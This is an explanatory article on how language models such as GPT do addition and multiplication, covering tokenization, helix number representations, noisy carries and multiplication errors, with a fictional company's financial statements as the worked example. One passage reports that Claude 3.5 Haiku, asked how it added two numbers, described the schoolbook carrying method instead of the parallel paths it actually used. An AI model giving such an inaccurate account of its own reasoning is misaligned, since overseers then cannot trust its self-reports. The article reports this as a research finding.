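# How GPT models handle arithmetic and mathematics, and what this means for analysing financial statements

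## GPT models, and what a financial statement asks of them

GPT models are OpenAI's family of language models, which power its chatbot ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns to predict the next piece of text. People give these models invoices, spreadsheets and annual reports, and expect correct figures. Recent GPT models are very strong at advanced mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model the company released in September 2026 scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) of research-level problems. OpenAI also trained that model for spreadsheets and other office work. Company accounts need far less mathematics, but more care with digits. How well a model handles them depends first on how it produces a number.

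### Predicting the next token

A GPT model reads and writes tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a long number usually breaks into tokens of one to three digits. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that at a basic level the model takes an input, calculates what is most likely to come next, and outputs it. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

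A GPT model learns to predict the next word by practice. Early in training, its predictions are close to random. Each round of training slightly adjusts its internal values, called weights, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could end with "right", "around" or "back". Because several endings fit, the software chooses with some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers on different days.

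"48,732 − 31,406 =" has only one correct continuation, but a GPT model produces its answer by the same procedure it uses to continue any other text. A pocket calculator's circuits instead apply one fixed rule to every column of digits, including the carry (the amount passed to the next column when a column comes to ten or more). The rule works the same way on numbers nobody has typed in before, so the calculator adds exactly as long as the numbers fit its display. A language model's weights may come to hold something that behaves like this rule, but no engineer put it there, and nothing in the design guarantees that the model will learn it.

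Switching off the randomness does not help much with this. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) gave GPT-5.2 increasingly large multiplications and told it to reply with only the integer. The measure assumes the model always picks its most likely token. GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

### Three ways to answer a sum

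Sato's instruction forced GPT-5.2 to answer at once, so all the calculation had to happen inside the network while it produced the few tokens of the result.

A model can also write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so the steps serve as scratch paper. Reasoning models do this routinely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond.

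With tool use, the model passes the calculation to a separate program. It writes a request, often a line or two of computer code, and the program runs it and returns the result as text. The arithmetic is as exact as a calculator's, but the model still has to call the tool, give it the right numbers and copy the result correctly. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested several models on adding pairs of numbers between 1 and 100 digits long. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model, including GPT-5, except Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. That system still made a few errors because it either did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

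On financial material, the choice between these methods can matter more than the choice of model. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 95 annual reports from Chinese liquor companies, using ratios that need figures from two different statements. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got 37.9% right when it answered at once, 42.1% with a chain of thought and 59.8% when it wrote code. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, got 6.9%, 29.3% and 42.7%. Better arithmetic doesn't account for all of the gain from code, because that method also made the model list the relevant figures in a separate first pass and let it correct code that failed. When it only had to read a figure off the page, GPT-oss-120B scored 92.6% with all three methods.

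Written reasoning is slow and costs money. On the spreadsheet questions in *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 57.7% without reasoning to 80.4% with it, but it wrote about eleven times as many tokens per question. More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Gemini 3 on basic number tasks with minimal and with high "thinking". High thinking raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on longer numbers but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter ones.

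It is also hard to measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to give only the final answer and show no working under any circumstances, but a third of the time the models answered at length anyway. To get an immediate answer, the researchers had to write the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off 16 tokens later. For the most accurate model they tested, a chain of thought seemed to add 2.7 percentage points on competition mathematics compared with requesting a direct answer, and 16.0 points compared with forcing one. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. An arithmetic score therefore means little unless it is reported with whether the tester allowed written steps, a tool,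 or neither, and how the tester enforced this.

A model's score also depends on how its answers are marked. Suppose a company's assets come to 36,528 and a model gives the total as 36,828. The answer fails under exact match, which requires every digit to agree. It passes under a 1% tolerance, because the error is 0.8%. Digit-by-digit marking gives it four marks out of five. On the longer numbers, Ni scored the same set of GPT-5.4 answers at 40.2% by exact match and 65.2% by digits. A tolerance is fair for a ratio that an analyst will quote to one decimal place, but a total that must agree with another total should be marked by exact match.

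### The three statements

Accounts consist of totals that must agree. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares the income statement to a flight of stairs. Revenue, the money from sales, is at the top. The first step down subtracts the cost of the goods sold, which leaves gross profit. Further steps subtract the expenses of running the business, then interest, then tax, leaving net income at the bottom. The statement covers a period, usually a year or a quarter.

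The balance sheet lists what the company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and what would be left for the owners if it sold the assets and paid the debts (equity), all on a single day. The cash flow statement again covers a period, and tracks cash in three parts: operations, investment and financing. It usually starts from net income and adds back expenses that took no cash, such as depreciation, the charge for wear and tear on equipment. Investors want it because even a profitable company can run short of cash to pay its bills. *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities*, from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, makes this point to beginners.

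Two equalities hold the statements together:

assets = liabilities + equity

opening cash + net cash flow = closing cash

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) lists several others that a checker can test. One is that net income on the income statement must equal the net income at the top of the cash flow statement. An equality like this between two statements is called a cross-statement link.

### An invented company

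The company below is fictional. It buys and sells goods, owns some plant, borrows from a bank and pays its owners a dividend. All amounts are in thousands of dollars, and operating expenses include depreciation.

| Line item | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Income statement* | | |
| Revenue | 48,732 | 53,918 |
| Cost of sales | 31,406 | 35,187 |
| Gross profit | 17,326 | 18,731 |
| Operating expenses | 11,958 | 12,604 |
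| Interest | 412 | 436 |
| Tax | 1,239 | 1,423 |
| Net income | 3,717 | 4,268 |
| *Balance sheet at year end* | | |
| Cash | 3,200 | 4,518 |
| Receivables (owed by customers) | 6,100 | 6,890 |
| Inventory | 5,300 | 5,720 |
| Plant | 17,800 | 19,400 |
| Total assets | 32,400 | 36,528 |
| Payables (owed to suppliers) | 4,900 | 5,260 |
| Debt | 7,500 | 8,000 |
| Equity | 20,000 | 23,268 |
| Total liabilities and equity | 32,400 | 36,528 |

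In year 2 the company charged 2,100 of depreciation, spent 3,700 on new plant (its capital spending) and paid 1,000 in dividends. Those three figures and the changes in the balance sheet are enough to build the cash flow statement.

| Cash flow statement | Year 2 |
|---|---:|
| Net income | 4,268 |
| Depreciation, added back | 2,100 |
| Rise in receivables | −790 |
| Rise in inventory | −420 |
| Rise in payables | 360 |
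| Cash from operations | 5,518 |
| Capital spending | −3,700 |
| New debt | 500 |
| Dividends | −1,000 |
| Net cash flow | 1,318 |

The signs take some thought. Receivables rose by 790 because customers had not yet paid for some of the year's sales, so that part of the profit brought in no cash. The adjustment for payables has the opposite sign because the company had received goods it had not yet paid for.

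The accounts balance, with assets equal to liabilities plus equity in both years (32,400 and 36,528). Opening cash of 3,200 plus the net cash flow of 1,318 gives the 4,518 on the year 2 balance sheet. Equity grows by the profit the company kept, so it ends year 2 at 20,000 + 4,268 − 1,000 = 23,268. Plant grows by what the company bought, less depreciation, and ends at 17,800 + 3,700 − 2,100 = 19,400. Real accounts have more lines. The filings of 43 large American companies that Panda used averaged 37 line items (labelled rows) for the current year, after much simplification.

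### What an analyst does with the figures

Professional analysts look for trends in the line items, compute ratios, and combine the two to form an expectation about future earnings, according to *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024). Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev had GPT-4 follow the same steps to forecast whether profits would rise. For a language model, it helps to divide the work into smaller operations, because they go wrong in different ways.

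The analyst has to find the right figure, such as year 2 inventory, without taking year 1's by mistake. Some figures then have to be added, such as the four assets, and others divided to give ratios. Net income over revenue is the net margin, 7.9% in year 2, and net income over the average of opening and closing equity is the return on equity, 19.7%. Return on equity needs figures from two statements and two years, and the analyst has to know that the convention is to use an average. Comparing means setting the 7.9% margin against the previous year's 7.6%, or against a competitor's. Checking means testing whether the statements agree with one another. Panda treats this as a separate skill from calculation, since the numbers are already on the page and the analyst has to decide whether to believe them. Projecting means carrying the figures forward into year 3. Finally, the analyst has to judge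 whether the company is sound, which no formula can settle.

Most of these operations supply numbers to the next, so errors carry forward. Ni calls this a "weakest link" problem, because one wrong intermediate number spoils an otherwise flawless chain of logic. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only about 82% of the time.

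Small changes matter less in prose than in figures. Replacing "sales grew markedly" with "sales rose strongly" keeps the meaning, and a misspelt word is easy to spot. Changing a digit changes the amount, and the wrong digit looks just as plausible as the right one. Zhao and colleagues draw the same contrast with creative writing, noting that a net margin has to be exact.

Profit makes this worse, because it is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose a model misreads one digit of year 2 cost of sales, taking 35,187 as 35,787, which is 1.7% too high. If it then calculates the rest of the income statement from that figure, with the other costs and the tax as printed, it gets a net income of 3,668 instead of 4,268. Profit that grew by 14.8% now seems to have fallen by 1.3%. The same error of 600 in the value of the plant would change total assets by 1.6% and hardly affect anyone's opinion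 of the company, so the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. The incorrect income statement still adds up, and the error becomes visible only when someone compares its net income with the cash flow statement, which starts from 4,268.

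## How a model reads numbers and adds them

In year 2, the invented company's cost of sales of 35,187 and gross profit of 18,731 add up to revenue of 53,918. Before a GPT model adds the two figures, software called a tokenizer splits them into tokens, and where it splits them affects how often the model gets the sum right.

### From digits to tokens

A tokenizer usually gives a token to each of the strings of characters that appear most often in a large collection of text. This method splits numbers inconsistently. In GPT-3, one three-digit number could be a single token while the next took two. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how OpenAI made the splitting consistent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tokenizer for these models has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it splits longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. Google's PaLM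 and Meta's first two Llama models instead gave each digit its own token.

| How the tokenizer cuts | Tokens for the revenue figure |
|---|---|
| One digit at a time | 5 · 3 · 9 · 1 · 8 |
| Threes from the left (typed as 53918) | 539 · 18 |
| Threes from the right (typed as 53,918) | 53 · , · 918 |

The comma forces the last grouping because the tokenizer has no token that mixes digits and commas. Grouping from the right keeps place values aligned. If someone adds the company's two years of revenue without commas, 53918 + 48732 = 102650, the inputs split into 539 · 18 and 487 · 32, and the answer into 102 · 650. The first token is in hundreds in both inputs but in thousands in the total, so the answer's tokens don't line up with the inputs' tokens. With commas, 918 and 732 line up with 650, and 53 and 48 line up with 102.

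Singh and Strouse measured the effect of commas on 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, after showing the model eight solved examples. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them, and GPT-4 went from 84.4% to 98.9%. Dollar signs or hash marks in the same places worked about as well as commas, so familiarity with normal punctuation does not explain the gain. Padding the numbers with spaces, without separating their digits, did not help, so the extra computation that extra tokens allow does not explain it either.

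Accuracy fell mainly on sums like the one above, where the total has more digits than either input. GPT-3.5 scored 8.25% on these when the numbers had no commas. Whenever it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. When the total was as long as one of the inputs, the grouping of digits made little difference. Asking the model to repeat the problem with commas before answering recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

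These models date from 2023. A GPT-4 update that June narrowed the gap, but the gap widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Printed accounts already have commas, but figures exported from a database often do not.

### Numbers on a helix

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token. Anyone with the model's weights can record these vectors, and can alter them to see how the answer changes.

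Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this with three open models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J (which, despite its name, is not an OpenAI model) 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. In all three, the vector for a number *a* came close to a formula with nine ingredients:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

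C is a table of fixed weights that spreads the nine values over the whole vector. The first value is the number *a* itself, which increases in a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the circles take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. On the circle of 10, for example, 7, 17 and 87 share a position, so a number's position on that circle gives its last digit. The circle of 2 separates odd from even. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, the shape of a spring.

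Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning these circles like the hands of a clock, and call this the "Clock" method. For 36 + 59, the circle of 10 has 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which gives 5, the last digit of the sum. On the circle of 100, 36 hundredths of a turn plus 59 hundredths makes 95 hundredths, which gives 95 and matches that last digit. The method doesn't need to carry a 1, because passing 10 only starts another turn of the circle of 10.

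GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, in stages. It first represents each number as a helix at that number's position in the text. Components mostly in layers 9 to 14 then copy both helices to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a + b* there, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers.

A pattern in the vectors could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it with activation patching. They ran the model on one sum and saved the vector for the first number. Then they ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the saved one, and measured how far the score for the answer to the first sum rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by up to 8.34 with the real vector and by up to 7.21 with one computed from the helix formula. A standard statistical summary with the same nine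 dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. Deleting the helix from the vectors did roughly as much harm as deleting the vectors altogether.

The model uses circles to add because the line that numbers also lie along is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors that matched them almost perfectly (an R² of 0.997). But adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums under 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

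Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, although they suspect it relies on identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Their evidence for the Clock was also weaker in Llama than in the other two models. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has since found that Llama 3.1 8B uses circular number features. To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February.

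### Rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had come to a different view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, after examining neurons, the individual units within a layer, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found that most of the important neurons each follow a simple rule. During "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3-8B responds strongly because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. Each rule adds a little to the scores of some answers, and 158 gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

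They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into rules of this kind. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The problems that Llama 3-8B got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules.

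A third description, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), finds that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

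An explanation that a model gives after its answer is therefore poor evidence of how it reached a total. A chain of thought, which comes before the answer, is better evidence but not proof.

Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explains that the researchers trace steps through a "replacement model" in which more readable parts replace some of the original ones.

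The three descriptions overlap more than they conflict. A plot of a neuron's responses will show a rule about last digits if the neuron uses the circle of 10, and a rule about ranges if it uses the straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J vary with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Anthropic similarly describes one path for approximate size and another for the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features, but consider them one part of a more complicated mechanism.

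Researchers still disagree about whether this process amounts to an algorithm. If it does, GPT-J executes it badly, since it gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The low answers were no more common in sums that needed a carry, which suggests that forgotten carries don't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last stage, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, so an answer 10 away from the right one also scores well.

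All these experiments used numbers small enough to fit in one token. A figure like 35,187 takes at least two, so the model has to pass information from one token to the next.

### Carrying from column to column

A person adds 35,187 and 18,731 from right to left. The tens digits add up to 11 and the thousands digits to 13, so the person carries a 1 from each of these columns to the next column on the left. The table shows each carried 1 in bold in the column it is added to.

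| Column | Digits | Column sum | Carry potential | Carry in | Digit written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Units | 7 + 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Tens | 8 + 3 | 11 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 7 | 8 | 1.18 | **1** | 9 |
| Thousands | 5 + 8 | 13 | 0.918 | 0 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3 + 1 | 4 | 1.3918 | **1** | 5 |

A language model that answers immediately writes the same total from left to right. To start with 5 rather than 4, it has to account for a carry from columns it has not yet written.

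In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how models make mistakes in addition, mainly using Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. On the held-back test problems, it got 86% of the digits right but only 28% of the complete totals. At the digit position they analysed most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one.

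Their explanation uses a quantity they call the carry potential. For each column, this is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum for the column after that divided by 100, and so on. For the thousands column above, it is 8/10 + 11/100 + 8/1000 = 0.918. Rounding the potential down gives the true carry into the column, which here is 0.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds an estimate of this potential, blurred by random noise, and rounds the estimate down. They call this "noisy quantisation", quantisation being the conversion of a continuous value into a whole number. A potential of 1.5 is safe, because a little noise leaves it between 1 and 2. At 0.98 or 1.02, the same noise can add a carry that does not exist or lose one that does. If δ is the part of the potential after the decimal point and σ the typical size of the noise, then

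chance of an error = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than z standard deviations above its average. Qwen3-4B's errors followed this curve fairly closely, with peaks near whole numbers and very few errors in between. The best fit put the noise at about 0.05.

With that much noise, the model is most likely to make an error in the thousands column of the revenue sum. That column's potential is 0.918, which is 0.082 short of a carry, and the formula gives a 5% chance that the model wrongly adds one and writes 54,918, overstating revenue by $1 million. In every other column the chance of an error is well under 0.1%. The 5% is an illustration and probably too high for this sum, because Wen and colleagues found that noise increases when the numbers are longer or there are more of them.

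The second effect was large. The estimated noise rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, errors can occur in any column, and even a potential exactly halfway between two whole numbers produces one nearly 5% of the time. A list of operating expenses often has more than five lines.

Further tests support the idea that the carry is the weak point. Wen and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from Qwen3-4B's vectors. Combining the classifiers' column sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the true column sum and the classifiers' carry. They also pushed vectors toward a larger or smaller carry, which changed the digit the model wrote. In the cases they show, a smaller push was enough when the potential was close to a whole number.

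Singh and Strouse's finding that GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly depended on how many carries a sum required is consistent with this, because in Wen and colleagues' account the number of carries matters less than how near each column is to the threshold. The riskiest column in the revenue sum, for example, receives no carry. The few errors that GPT-3.5 made when numbers had commas also fit this account. Of 25 wrong totals, 24 were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive.

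### From small models to current ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with four to eight billion weights, because outsiders cannot inspect the vectors of OpenAI's flagship models. The models studied differ from the flagship models in more than size. Wen and colleagues chose models that read numbers one digit at a time, and they expect similar patterns in models with multi-digit tokens but have not shown them. Small models also differ from one another. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found a pattern of multiplication errors in Qwen models that did not appear in Llama or Gemma models of similar size.

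The studies therefore cannot give an error rate for a current GPT model or show that it stores numbers on a helix. As Bolton and colleagues note, commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use a tool for larger calculations. A reasoning model can also write out a long addition column by column, which reduces it to sums like 5 + 8 that small models already do well.

The small models show that training on text can produce a method of addition that is usually right but has no exact carrying rule. GPT-5, a larger model, also lost accuracy on long additions in the *AI-rithmetic* tests, though it is unknown whether its errors have the same cause. When a model produces a total without a tool, the most likely mistake on this evidence is a figure of about the right size with one digit off by one, which adding the column again will catch.

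## Why multiplication and division are harder

Suppose an analyst expects the invented company's net income of 4,268 to grow by 6.4% in year 3. The forecast is 4,268 × 1.064 = 4,541.152, or about 4,541. Apart from the decimal point, this is a multiplication of two four-digit numbers, 4,268 and 1,064, and older GPT models nearly always failed at that size. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones.

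### How products combine into digits

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds the results in columns. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write this as a formula. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ is the units digit of the first number and b₁ the tens digit of the second. Then for each column k:

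s_k = the sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

digit written = (s_k + carry in) mod 10

carry out = (s_k + carry in) ÷ 10, rounded down

"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, which is the number's last digit. The running sum in the table is s_k plus the carry-in.

| Column | Products of digits | s_k | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Units | 8×4 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
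| Tens | 6×4 + 8×6 | 72 | 3 | 75 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 2×4 + 6×6 + 8×0 | 44 | 7 | 51 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4×4 + 2×6 + 6×0 + 8×1 | 36 | 5 | 41 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 4×6 + 2×0 + 6×1 | 30 | 4 | 34 | 4 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×0 + 2×1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Millions | 4×1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When a model adds two numbers, each column holds two digits and a carry of at most 1. In this multiplication, the thousands column holds four products, and the carry into it depends on six more to its right, so ten of the sixteen products affect the thousands digit. A small change to an input also changes more digits of the result. If net income were 4,269, the product would be 4,542,216, which differs in four digits. Raising cost of sales by 1 in the earlier revenue sum would change only the last digit of the total.

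The first and last digits of the product are easier to work out. The last digit depends only on 8 × 4, and the rough size of the two numbers nearly determines the first, but neither shortcut works for the digits in between.

### Training a small model to multiply

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, to multiply four-digit numbers. They used 80,800 examples, about one in a thousand of the possible pairs, so the models had to learn a method rather than a table of answers. They wrote every number with its digits reversed, units first, so that carries ran in the direction the model writes.

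With ordinary training on only questions and answers, a two-layer model got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete products. A twelve-layer model did no better.

A second two-layer model was also trained on the working. For 12 × 34, the working would be 48 + 360, with a running total of 408. In each round of training, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer were left. After training, the model answered immediately and got 100% of the test problems right.

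To see what the model had learned, Bai and colleagues examined its attention, the mechanism by which it copies information from earlier positions in the text. In the first layer, each attention head (a unit that does this copying) copies from just two digits, one from each number, and stores a blend of their vectors from which the model can work out their product. When the model writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieve the blends for that column. For the hundreds digit of the forecast, the model needs 2×4, 6×6 and 8×0, plus any carry from the tens. Before it began to answer, it had stored the digits for these products at the positions of the second number's units and hundreds digits. The researchers describe this pattern as a tree because pairs of digits combine into products, which then combine into an answer digit.

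The ordinarily trained model never built this tree. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but made no further progress on the four digits in between. Changing an input digit had little effect on the model's scores for some middle digits that should have depended on that input. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a state that no small adjustment could improve. A likely reason is that learning one more product helps a model little while others are missing, since the missing products can still change the digit to almost anything.

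To test their explanation, they again trained a model without any written working, but this time it also had to predict the running sum from the table above at each digit. With this addition, a two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. The earlier failure therefore came from the training, not from a lack of capacity. The failure isn't universal either, since another team fine-tuned a model with two billion weights on multiplication and reached 95% accuracy.

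### Is the layout to blame?

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication itself does not require connections between distant digits. Children who multiply on paper handle only two digits and a carry at a time, because the layout puts the numbers they need next to each other. The distant connections appear when someone writes the problem as a single line of digits and gives it to a network with a fixed number of steps.

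Wei laid out the multiplication of two binary numbers on a grid, with the product of digit i of one number and digit j of the other in cell (i, j). At each step the values move diagonally towards the first column, where carries pass from one cell to the next, so every operation involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights, which applies the same rule to every cell repeatedly, learned this procedure from numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied every test pair correctly at all the lengths Wei tried, up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

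The grid can't be the whole explanation, because Wei also gave it to five other networks, including transformers. All five learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed completely when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. The successful network also had a lot of help, because the grid already contained all the products of digits, the training data showed the correct result of each step, and the network could take as many steps as it needed, about 4,100 for the longest numbers. Bai and colleagues' successful model, however, read its digits in a single line and had only two layers, though it handled numbers of just one length.

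Wei accepts that the distant connections are real for a transformer that reads digits in a line. GPT models read digits this way, so the middle digits are hard for them under either explanation. A GPT model can change Wei's other condition, the number of steps, by writing out its working.

### What written steps add

A model's layers run one after another. A layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on another's result usually has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it produces each token. If the model writes out an intermediate result, it can use it as input and run through all its layers again for the next step.

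Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰ (summarised in Zhang, 2025, *Comprehension Without Competence*). These are the problems that a circuit of simple counting units can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. But if the model writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T components can.

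Multiplication and division both belong to TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model doing them without written steps. It also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a model that can do this, and the two-layer models above succeeded or failed depending on how they were trained. For numbers of the size found in accounts, written steps help mainly because each step is easier to learn and to get right.

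For the forecast, a model could write 4,268 × 1,000 = 4,268,000, 4,268 × 60 = 256,080 and 4,268 × 4 = 17,072, then add these two at a time. Adding them all at once can undo the benefit of splitting up the multiplication. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model wrote out products such as 9 × 4 correctly, gave them the right number of zeros, and could add two numbers almost perfectly. But its training format required it to add as many as nine terms in one step, and it scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication.

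Larger models already tend towards particular methods. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) compared three written methods in two Qwen models and found that splitting a number by place value, as above, came most naturally to both. After the models were trained on worked examples of one method or another, 235 answers changed between right and wrong, 230 of them from right to wrong. Training on the general style of worked answers also did harm, so the particular method may not be the cause.

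These retrained models repeatedly left out one of the partial products. If a model left out 4,268 × 60 in the forecast, it would get 4,285, which is the correct answer for growth of 0.4% instead of 6.4%. The total looks reasonable, and only someone who reads the working will see that a line is missing.

### What wrong products look like

In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues reported on the errors that models make when they multiply without written steps. They tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The best model got 60.8% right and the worst 25.0%.

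In addition, errors can be explained by noise that pushes a carry over a threshold. For two-digit multiplications in Qwen3.5-2B, the curve based on this explanation fitted the errors worse than a flat line. One reason may be that carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, the tens column comes to 170, so 17 is carried into the hundreds column. Carries still mattered, since accuracy fell as more columns produced a carry.

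In the tens column, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits instead tended to be odd when the correct digit was odd and even when it was even. This happened in 92.7% of the errors in that column, whereas random guessing would give 44.4%. The tens digit of 4,541,152 is 5, so a wrong answer would usually have 1, 3, 7 or 9 there rather than the neighbouring 4 or 6. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one, as in addition.

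Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the exact digit. That would fit the circular number features in the previous section, one of which separates odd from even. Bai and colleagues' successful model also clearly separated odd digits from even ones. But the pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at about 68% and 70%, and absent from Llama and Gemma.

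Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, close enough to look right. An error in the tens column also leaves the last digit correct, so an analyst who quickly checked only the size and the last digit would miss it.

Sato's tests of Qwen2.5 models suggest that the kind of mistake changes as models get larger. The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1. The second largest made its first mistake at 34 × 29, giving 1,006 instead of 986, an error a person might make when carrying. The smallest model was also more likely to be right about numbers that are common in web text, which suggests it relied on memory, and this link almost disappeared in the largest two. GPT-5.2's mistake on 127 × 82 also looks like a carrying error, because carrying 5 instead of 6 from the tens column gives the same answer.

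### Accuracy by number of digits in 2026

That mistake, which Sato reported in January 2026, shows where GPT-5.2's answers stop being perfect when it has to reply at once. It doesn't show how quickly they get worse. In April 2026, Balter and colleagues measured this for several models without tools. They rated each problem by its load, the total number of digits multiplied by the number of digits that are not zero. The forecast has eight digits, seven of them not zero, so its load is 56. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. For GPT-5.4 it is

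chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(11.08 − 0.161 × load))

The curves give these estimates for typed numbers with no zeros:

| Model, April 2026 | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |

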